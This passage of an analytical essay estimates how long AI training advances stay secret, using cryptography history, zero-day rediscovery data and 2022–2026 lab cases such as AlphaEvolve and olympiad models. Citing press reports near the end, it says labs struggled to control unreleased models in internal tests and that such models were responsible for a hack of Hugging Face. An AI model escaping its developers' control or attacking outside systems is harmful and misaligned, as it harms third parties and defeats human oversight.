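The answer probably differs by company. Moonshot had put long chains of thought aside because of their cost, and without o1 it might have left them there for a long time. DeepSeek needed less encouragement because it had the algorithm and was about to have a much stronger base model, and it would very likely have tried the two together. It might have stopped after a modest gain like the one it reported in February 2024, but the long training run for R1-Zero was cheap enough that somebody there would probably have tried it before long.

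For the other companies, the speed of the fastest rival matters more than the average. If five companies each had a 5% chance per month of finding the method unaided, the chance that at least one would find it within six months would be 79%. The 5% is only an illustration, and the companies' chances are not really independent, because they read the same papers and use similar base models. If the first to succeed had been DeepSeek, which publishes its methods, the rest would soon have had the recipe too, and would have been copying R1 instead of o1.

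On this evidence, o1's launch probably brought the first copies forward by several months, perhaps by as much as a year. It is hard to believe that they would have taken several years longer without the launch, since the algorithm was public, suitable base models were arriving and two companies found similar simple methods within 130 days. But Sung's account of Moonshot and the close timing of the releases also make it hard to believe that the launch had no effect.

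Most of that effect could have come from the announcement alone. Public access to o1-preview mainly added commercial pressure, which may have mattered most to Google and Anthropic. Among the early copies with a published method, only the Shanghai group's model clearly required access to OpenAI's models.

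## Earlier methods kept wholly secret, and how long rediscovery took

Rivals learned from a rumour, and then from an announcement, that something like o1 was possible. We have to look outside AI to see how long a method can stay with its inventors when outsiders don't know it exists. Two of the best-known cases come from cryptography, where secret research stayed two to sixteen years ahead of public research. Researchers have also measured how quickly industrial technology leaks to rivals and how often two people find the same software flaw.

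### Public-key cryptography

In traditional cryptography, two people who want to exchange coded messages first have to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this step. Anyone can encrypt a message with a key that the receiver has published, but only the receiver can decrypt it.

James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that this was possible. According to Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Ellis had been intrigued by an earlier idea, classified by the US government, in which the sender needs no key because the receiver does all the work. Ellis's own scheme used large tables and was thoroughly impractical. It still proved that the idea could work, but only to people inside the agency.

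His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. In a toy version, the receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 5, and publishes only their product, 15. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 15th power, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The receiver can work out from the two primes that cubing undoes the encryption. The cube of 8 is 512, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15. Real keys use primes so large that nobody can recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

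| Step | GCHQ, in secret | Universities, in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman (Stanford), 1976 | About 6 years |
| A practical method using large primes, now called RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (MIT), 1977 | Between 3 and 4 years |
| A related way to agree on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |

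Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, and GCHQ disclosed it only in 1997. According to a note on an online copy of Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), Ross Anderson questioned the agency's account, but Schneier on Security reported that experts believed it. GCHQ later released two of Ellis's 1970 papers, as The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* describes.

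Wiener thought that knowing a problem has an answer gets a scientist about halfway to finding it. GCHQ knew from January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but took nearly four years to find a usable method. In public, the same step took about a year, from Diffie and Hellman's paper to RSA. Two examples can't settle much, but knowing that a solution exists may help a lot more when many people know it.

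Rediscovery would probably take less time in AI than these gaps suggest. Diffie and Hellman more or less created the academic field, so in 1970 GCHQ had few competitors outside government. A lab with a secret training method has several well-funded rivals, whose staff read the same papers and work on the same problems. But a rival lab may have to use thousands of chips to find out whether an idea works, whereas Cocks needed no costly experiments.

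GCHQ was also slow to use the discovery, so it had less to give away. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that the agency was not sure the method was foolproof. In *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Malcolm Williamson acknowledged that his version was secure only until someone found a good algorithm for breaking it. LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* reports a different motive for the secrecy, to hide how closely GCHQ worked with its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA). An AI lab would want to use a better training method straight away, so many more employees would have to know about it.

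### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM kept a powerful way of breaking ciphers secret for much longer. Its researchers called it the T attack, and researchers now call it differential cryptanalysis. The IBM team already knew about it when they designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, a cipher for businesses that the US government adopted in 1977. A member of the team revealed this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994).

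DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round it combines parts of the message with parts of the secret key, using an operation called XOR that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. An attacker who doesn't know the key soon loses track of a single message. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker instead encrypts two messages, a and b, and follows the difference between them. The key k then cancels out:

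(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

DES also passes the bits through lookup tables, which turn a given input difference into some output differences more often than others. For one particular input difference to the first table, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs give the same output difference, compared with two pairs if all 16 possible output differences were equally common. The attacker can link likely steps across the rounds to predict how the final messages will differ, and pairs that fit the prediction reveal parts of the key.

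IBM's team chose the tables to keep these probabilities low. Breaking the full cipher this way takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the secret key. The government published the full cipher but not the reasons for its design. After talking to the NSA, the team had concluded that publishing the reasons would reveal the attack and end an American advantage over other countries.

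Some of the ideas first appeared in public in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke a simple version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began to study the subject that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and other papers soon followed. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) describes an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. IBM was therefore about 14 years ahead of the first public hints and 16 years ahead of full publication.

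Like o1's launch, Shamir's demonstration proved a result but withheld the method, which someone else published within about a year. However, Murphy could have started from den Boer's work instead, so the demonstration may have made no difference.

Anyone could study DES throughout those years. Coppersmith notes that outsiders worked out several of the design rules from the finished cipher, and many people suspected that IBM was concealing a weakness. So a product can be public for more than a decade without leading outsiders to the knowledge behind it. A lab that releases a model trained with a secret method might likewise keep the method secret, particularly if users see only a somewhat better model and have no reason to suspect a new method.

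The length of the delay is harder to apply to AI. The attack was hard to discover by studying DES, because the cipher's designers had strengthened it against the attack, and the first public results came from work on another cipher. DeepSeek similarly found that its reinforcement learning failed on small models but worked on larger ones. But AI labs constantly try their ideas on new and better models, and they have a strong commercial reason to do so.

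### How quickly industrial secrets leak

GCHQ and the NSA could rely on secrecy laws and vetted staff. AI labs are more like ordinary companies, whose employees change jobs and talk to people in the same trade. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield reported on 100 research-heavy American firms in thirteen manufacturing industries. He examined how soon rivals learned that a firm had decided to develop a major new product or process, and how soon they learned in detail what it was and how it worked.

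Rivals generally learned of the decision within about 12 to 18 months, and of the details of a new product or process within about a year. If a project took longer than 18 months, rivals would therefore usually have known about it before it was finished. Most of these firms' secrets got out too soon for the slow, independent rediscovery seen in cryptography to matter much.

These averages combine new products, which rivals can buy and take apart, with production processes, which stay inside the factory. One would expect processes to leak more slowly, but engineers can pass on what they know. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at American steel minimills about their knowledge of how to run a plant. All four of the largest firms in the sample traded this know-how, including the two that had developed a lot of it themselves.

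A training method is a process in this sense, and the model is the product. If a lab releases neither, rivals have to rely on talk, leaked documents and people who change employers. Mansfield's figures suggest rivals may learn about the method in these ways within a year or two, although he studied manufacturers in the 1980s and many of their new products would have gone on sale.

Learning about a technology also takes less time than using it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how ideas spread among American companies. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after a firm has done and written up some work of its own, so these lags include much more than the time taken to learn of an idea. They are also too long for AI, where DeepSeek published a method 130 days after o1-preview's launch.

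### How often people find the same software flaw

Software security provides much larger samples. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider manipulate the computer running a program. The person who finds one can report it so that it gets fixed, or keep it secret and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. The secret ends when someone else finds the same flaw and makes it public.

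*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used records from a private group that had kept more than 200 exploits between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over all 14 years.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that the 127 exploits with good enough dates lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted about 18 months or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would stay secret. Exploits that the group had bought lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people knew about them from the start.

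The average life of 6.9 years implies a higher yearly risk than 5.76%. If the risk of discovery is constant, as Ablon and Bogart assumed, outsiders find 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13%, of the remaining secrets each year. The 5.76% figure is the median of separate yearly percentages, which varied widely, and comes from a larger set of exploits, some of unknown status.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives a higher estimate. It used public and company records of 2,679 serious flaws and found that at least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that is only two flaws out of 57.

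In an earlier version of the paper, Herr and colleagues estimated an even higher rate, 15% to 20% a year, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. They lowered it after discovering that many of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from the same person reporting twice or Google's automatic testing system finding the same flaw again.

The two studies counted different events. Ablon and Bogart checked whether the public had found flaws that one skilled group was hiding. Herr and colleagues counted cases where two parties reported the same flaw to its developer, usually before a repair was public. Their sample therefore included only flaws that someone had already reported, and flaws that are easy to find are more likely to be reported. Many researchers also use the same automatic testing tools, which tend to find the same flaws, whereas the private group may have found more of its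 flaws by hand.

The reports were not always independent either. Herr and colleagues point out that when well-known researchers keep finding flaws in one program, others conclude that it is worth searching. Their findings are weak evidence that there is more to find. RAND's private group gave outsiders no such evidence, so RAND's data are the closer match for a wholly secret advance.

Brown, of the exploit company Exodus, disputed such long lifetimes. He told Motherboard for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average was closer to one year and the maximum was three.

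RAND's figures may also miss some rediscoveries. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the data small and possibly unusual, and notes that they show only how often flaws become public. If another group finds a flaw and also keeps it secret, the data don't include that rediscovery. Two AI labs could likewise hold the same internal-only advance for months, each believing it was ahead.

AI labs might also catch up faster than these rates suggest. Ablon and Bogart thought the low overlap could mean that flaws are very hard to find, or that there are so many that two searchers rarely pick the same one. In the second case, an outsider who misses one flaw may still get into the computer through another. Similarly, a rival lab doesn't need to find the leader's exact training method if it finds another that works about as well.

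Two discoveries made close together do not prove that one caused the other. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL had been in the code for years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other in 2014. But of the 77 Android flaws that more than one party reported, only 20 had a second report in the same month as the first.

### The secrets missing from history

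GCHQ's discovery and IBM's attack are famous because outsiders later found the same things and the original inventors then revealed they had been first. If IBM's team had never spoken, historians would credit the academics and nobody would know about the delay. If no academic had found the attack, it might still be secret. Cases of both kinds are missing from the record, so it is impossible to calculate a typical delay from the famous ones.

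Leaving out secrets that nobody has rediscovered makes the average time to rediscovery too short. Suppose secrets last 6.9 years on average and face a constant risk of discovery, as Ablon and Bogart assumed. Five years after a group of secrets began, outsiders would have found about 52% of them, and those would have lasted only 2.2 years on average. Someone who knew about only the rediscovered secrets would think secrecy lasted less than a third as long as it did.

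Famous cases also leave out secrets that were short-lived. A company that loses its advantage after three months has little reason to write about it decades later. This omission makes long delays like IBM's look more common than they are. It is unclear which of the two errors is larger.

Ablon and Bogart partly avoided the problem by starting with a list of secrets and tracking them over time, including the more than half that were still secret in March 2016. No comparable list exists for AI training methods, because only the labs know what they have kept secret.

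## 2022 to 2026: advances that AI labs used before releasing them, or did not release

AI labs have sometimes revealed that they had been using an advance for months before outsiders heard of it. The known cases are only those that somebody disclosed or leaked, but most have at least rough dates for when the lab had the advance and when someone else had something comparable.

### GPT-4 and the scaling laws

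OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, according to Buck Shlegeris. ChatGPT, which launched in between, ran on a weaker model. Outsiders expected OpenAI to make a GPT-4 but did not know how good it would be. Microsoft put the model into Bing in February 2023 but did not confirm that it was GPT-4 until five weeks later.

Google announced Gemini Ultra, which had similar test scores to GPT-4, in December 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Rivals therefore took 16 to 19 months to catch up from the end of GPT-4's pretraining, or 9 to 12 months from its release. Secrecy can explain at most seven months of the longer lag, and probably explains less, because OpenAI spent part of those seven months on further training and safety testing and did not have the finished model in August 2022. Rivals also had to find the chips and skills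 to build a model that large.

Around the same time, at least two labs knew something unpublished about how to spend a training budget. The computation needed for pretraining is roughly

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With a fixed budget, a lab has to choose between a larger model and more text. OpenAI's published advice from 2020 favoured larger models, and it trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that about 20 tokens per parameter was better. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, which needed about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. It beat Gopher, which was four times larger but had used only 300 billion tokens and a similar amount of computation.

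Shlegeris says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about this result before DeepMind published it, but he doesn't say how long before or how they found out. If each lab worked it out separately, three labs had the same secret at once and none gained much of a lead over the others. Separate discovery is quite likely, because any well-equipped lab can make this finding by training a range of small models and comparing them.

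Labs can also keep failures secret. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before others that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not be enough for massive gains in capability. A rival cannot easily learn this from a released model, and may have to use a lot of computing power to find out.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve computer programs. Google DeepMind announced it on 14 May 2025, after Google had been using one of its discoveries for more than a year.

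Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user provides a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that runs the program and scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks one earlier version of the program from a database to improve, and a few others for inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores.
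3. A language model suggests specific lines to replace.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It adds promising programs to the database, where they can become the starting point for later attempts.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so the search does not settle on one approach too early. Users can set easy tests that reject bad programs before more demanding tests begin. For the published version, Google used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to produce many suggestions and a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to produce occasional better suggestions.

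FunSearch, an earlier Google system from 2023, did something similar on a smaller scale. It changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and typically needs thousands of suggestions. It still depends on automatic scoring, so it cannot work on problems that require experiments by hand.

Google used an early version to improve Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. If a machine has free memory but no free processor capacity, it cannot take another job and the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives each suitable machine the score

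−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job would take half of each on one machine, which gives a score of −3. On another machine it would take half the free processor capacity but only an eighth of the free memory, which gives −4.875. The rule prefers the first machine, because the job would leave the second with plenty of memory and too little processor capacity to go with it.

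### What Google gained before it told anyone

The developers tested the scheduling rule in a simulator on records of past workloads, and checked it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen. Google then introduced it in all its data centres. Google DeepMind said in its announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that the rule had been in use for over a year, so an early AlphaEvolve must have existed by May 2024. The rule had no effect that an outsider could have noticed.

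| Where Google used AlphaEvolve | Result |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
| A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a routine used when running language models | 32% faster, with a 15% gain in the steps before and after it |
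| A circuit in Google's AI chips | Removed unnecessary bits, which other design software also caught |

Making the routine 23% faster cuts its running time by about 19%. If that reduces total training time by 1%, the routine must have taken up about 5% of training time, which is why the overall gain is so much smaller.

A saving of 1% is worth a lot of money to Google but gives it hardly any lead. A lab that triples its effective training computation every year, for example, gains an extra 1% about every three days. The time saved for engineers may have mattered more. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning such a routine went from several months of work to days, although Google DeepMind put the earlier figure at weeks in its announcement.

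AlphaEvolve also produced mathematical results that outsiders could check without relying on Google's figures for its data centres. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

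### How soon others copied AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues explained the method in detail, but Google did not release the code. According to the software index ecosyste.ms, a programmer created a public project for an open version, OpenEvolve, the day after the announcement. Five days later, on 20 May, the programmer reported the first results in Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025).

One of them was for a problem that Google had used, fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. OpenEvolve reached 2.634, which only matched the record from before AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues give that record as 2.6340 and AlphaEvolve's result as 2.6358, though OpenEvolve's developer considered 2.634 a match for AlphaEvolve's 2.635. alfredclwong (2025), a programmer who worked alone and reported a better result in June, pointed out that OpenEvolve had also needed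 some manual prompting.

Stronger versions followed in the autumn. In September the Japanese company Sakana AI released a system, described in *ShinkaEvolve*, that beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing result after only 150 attempts. The system also found a better formula for balancing the work within a type of large language model during training. *CodeEvolve* (October 2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

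After Google published the method, others made a rough copy in days and a comparable one in about four months. Google had kept the method secret for a year or more before that, and nobody announced an equivalent in that time, even though FunSearch was public and others had already reimplemented it. This suggests that publication made a large difference.

The timing may have other explanations. AlphaEvolve worked less well when its developers used only a small language model, so the better models available in 2025 probably made copying easier. Another lab could have had a similar system in 2024 and not disclosed it. But general progress in models can hardly explain why OpenEvolve began the day after AlphaEvolve's announcement.

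The copies reproduced AlphaEvolve but not the savings it brought Google. Although Novikov and colleagues published the scheduling rule in full, AlphaEvolve had fitted it to Google's machines and workloads. Another company would need its own records, a good simulator and a great many computers to gain as much from a similar rule.

Google used AlphaEvolve more widely after publication. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May 2026, the tool was regularly used to design AI chips and had taken two days to improve a memory-management method, work that would previously have taken people months. After benefiting from the tool privately, Google also began to let other companies use it. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, later announced that it was on general sale to the company's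 cloud customers.

### OpenAI's olympiad model

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model, which it had not released, had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, an exam for the world's best school students. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, said in posts quoted by Willison that the model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. Three former medallists had marked each proof independently. Wei added that OpenAI did not plan to release a model this good at maths for several months. Only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*.

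Google DeepMind announced official gold-medal results for a version of Gemini within days, far too soon for it to have copied OpenAI. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which presents a set of olympiad-style test problems, thanks Google's olympiad team for having used those problems to guide its work. Both companies had evidently been working towards the same goal, and OpenAI's secrecy before July gave it no visible lead.

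Models already on sale could also do nearly as well with some help. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, first posted in July, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, improve it, look for errors and correct them, repeating the last two steps until the proof passed the check five times. This solved five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been available before the exam. On its own, the model had scored 31.6%, even when it chose the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang had been using their error-checking method since well before the olympiad, so they had not needed OpenAI's result to think of it.

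DeepSeek published a way to train a model for this on 27 November, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement. Automatic checking of final answers, which had worked for R1, is not enough for proofs, because a wrong argument can end in the right answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, instead trained a model to mark proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They used another model to check that the faults it found were real. The model that wrote the proofs then received a reward of

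R = 0.76P + 0.24S

where P is the mark for the proof and S measures how accurately the model assessed its own work, provided that it used the required format. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5. If the model admits this and describes the faults correctly, it gets 0.62. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it gets at most 0.50. The model therefore has a reason to look for its own mistakes. With a lot of computation at test time, it also solved five of the six olympiad problems.

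The gap of 131 days is almost the same as the 130 days between o1-preview and R1, although this time OpenAI had released nothing. That fits the view that rivals learn most of what they need from an announcement. But this is only one comparison, and DeepSeek had advantages over a team that had to match OpenAI in July. Google had confirmed that the result was possible, better models had come out since, and solutions to the exam problems were already on the web.

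### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about a month after it began using the model internally, according to Shlegeris. Outsiders already knew something about the model from a draft web page that leaked in March. After the announcement, only selected organisations could use it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic disclosed detailed benchmark scores for the model, a large improvement in finding and exploiting software flaws, and wide use inside the company while the model was still in development. Staff reported being four times as productive on average. A competitor could not learn how to train such a model from any of this.

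It is harder to say when a rival matched Mythos Preview, because few people could compare it with other models. The clearest sign of a match came from OpenAI. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it might pose critical cybersecurity risks. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

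If Astra was at least as good at cybersecurity as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, OpenAI caught up within five months of that model's announcement and six months of its first internal use. But OpenAI's threshold does not directly compare the two models, and an earlier OpenAI model may already have matched Mythos Preview.

### The gaps compared

| Advance | When the lab had it | When outsiders learned of it | First comparable result known elsewhere | Gap from when the lab had it |
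|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, after pretraining | March 2023 | December 2023 to March 2024 | 16 to 19 months |
| Better balance of model size and text | Before March 2022 | March 2022 | At least three labs knew by then | Unknown |
| AlphaEvolve | By May 2024, in an early version | May 2025 | September 2025 | At least 16 months |
| Olympiad model | By July 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 (Google); November 2025 (DeepSeek, with its method) | Apparently very short for Google; at least four months for DeepSeek |
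| Claude Mythos Preview | About March 2026 | March to April 2026 | By September 2026 | Up to six months, if Astra was comparable |

The two longest gaps have different causes. GPT-4 was very expensive to build, and rivals needed most of a year to match it even after they could use it. AlphaEvolve was fairly cheap to imitate, so most of its gap came before publication. Disclosing a secret method shortens a lab's lead most when others could easily build it.

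o1, which OpenAI kept to itself for ten months after the first rumours, falls between them. It needed a strong pretrained model, but the additional training cost little. The other advances were not really secret for long enough to test the effect of secrecy. Google had its own olympiad model at about the same time as OpenAI, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview after only a month.

### Unreleased models in late 2026

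By August 2026 Anthropic was using a model that it did not intend to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed the model, called Model 2, in a long report on risk. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest released model, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic also said that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, so the company could not measure the difference well.

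The gap then seems to have widened. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) cited more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

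On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic can still use its strongest models itself during the pause, so the gap between the models it has and the models it sells could grow, though the 14-day wait slightly reduces the advantage this gives it.

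Outsiders have seen some of what these models can do. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. OpenAI released its proofs in October, and Anthropic's mathematician released the Riemann proof in November. The two companies may therefore have reached similar levels in mathematics at about the same time, each without access to the other's model. But labs choose when to publish proofs, so we can't tell from the dates which lab had such a model first.

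### What outsiders still learn

Shlegeris estimates, without much confidence, that working inside an AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The estimate covers information that would help someone make AI safer, and it compares insiders with an outsider who already hears a lot of gossip from AI researchers. He expected competition to shorten the advantage at first by making companies release models quickly, but thought it could grow again if one company pulled ahead.

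Laws now require some reporting about internal use, but mostly to governments. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to assess the risk of a catastrophe from models they use internally and to send the state a summary every three months. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that these summaries are confidential and need not include the underlying test data. No independent party checks the summaries. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers.

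New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws apply to models that a company uses "extensively" inside its own business, and neither defines the word. The European Union requires a detailed report when a company puts a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, the main document is a general description of how the company manages risk.

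A competitor cannot simply read a confidential report to the Californian government, so these laws do little to help it copy an advance. It learns more from what companies publish voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers also regularly publish scores on tests of AI research ability, the share of computing power that goes to internal models, and the kinds of work those models do.

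Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such details could help rivals. A disclosure about related models could reveal a new pretraining run long before release, and a description of internal work could suggest a use that nobody else had thought of. If a company showed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only general summaries or delaying publication, and giving sensitive details privately to regulators or auditors.

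Some information gets out through hacks or accidents. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of the AI company xAI's internal models. A rival that obtained either the information or the access could have learned much more than it would from a test score. Outsiders can also learn about unreleased models when the models cause harm outside the company. Mills says that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face.

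### An existence proof without a recipe

Official disclosures mostly show rivals that a result is possible, while giving them few clues about how it was achieved and few outputs to study. This helps rivals more if they had doubted the result was possible. OpenAI's olympiad result showed that a language model could write rigorous proofs that many people had thought were years away. Anthropic's statement that Model 2 was noticeably better at internal tasks would surprise nobody, because every lab expects its next model to be better. Rivals also could not tell whether the improvement came from more computing power, better data or a new method.

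The launch of o1 was much more informative than a score alone, because OpenAI also gave clues to the method. A score can justify spending more money, but it gives little guidance on how to spend it.

Published results include some outputs, such as mathematical proofs, that a competitor can study or add to its own training data. But a finished proof usually leaves out the failed attempts that led to it, and a few hundred proofs are far fewer than the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train R1. The selected users of a restricted model can see many more outputs, but a company can monitor a small group more easily than the general public.

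Risk disclosures are least likely to reveal methods that make research cheaper or faster without making any single model look much more dangerous. For example, Google's scheduling rule saved computing power for over a year, and no test of Gemini's abilities would have revealed it. Under current laws, a lab could report every dangerous capability and still keep a better training method secret. Rivals might notice only that the lab's models were improving faster than their own.

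## When the lab's own AI makes the advance

People at OpenAI worked out the method behind o1, and people at other companies then did the same. AI systems have begun to take over part of this work, and in automated AI research they do a large share of it, such as proposing ideas, writing code and running experiments. A lab might, for example, ask a thousand copies of its best model to make training cheaper. Each copy would change something in the training program, test the change on a small model and report the result, and the lab would keep the changes that helped. Google has used AlphaEvolve in roughly this way on a few routines. If a lab ran most of its research like this, its methods might be easier to keep secret but also easier for rivals to rediscover.

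### How much of the research AI does now

OpenAI has published the most detail. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running agents, AI systems that work through tasks on their own, for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each human day. But OpenAI was measuring effort, not output, so an agent that runs all day and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

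People still chose what to work on, judged the results and decided what to scale up. Planning made up a tiny share of the text that agents wrote. Of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in. Agents helped most with troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers. In August, researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. However, The Rundown AI pointed out that OpenAI also had more computing power by then, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from agents.

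In November OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The company estimated that in October agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August.

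Google was more cautious in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on the model of that name, concluding that AI had not significantly sped up its AI research from end to end. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's account of the report, AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview The News International published at the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

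Both statements could be true. Suppose a project takes 10 days of coding followed by 40 days of waiting for chips and results. If agents cut the coding to 2 days, the staff will notice an enormous change in their work, but the whole project will only shrink from 50 days to 42. Google's report is the better evidence on overall speed, at least up to October, because the company also tracked its models' abilities with an internal index, which had risen at a steady rate.

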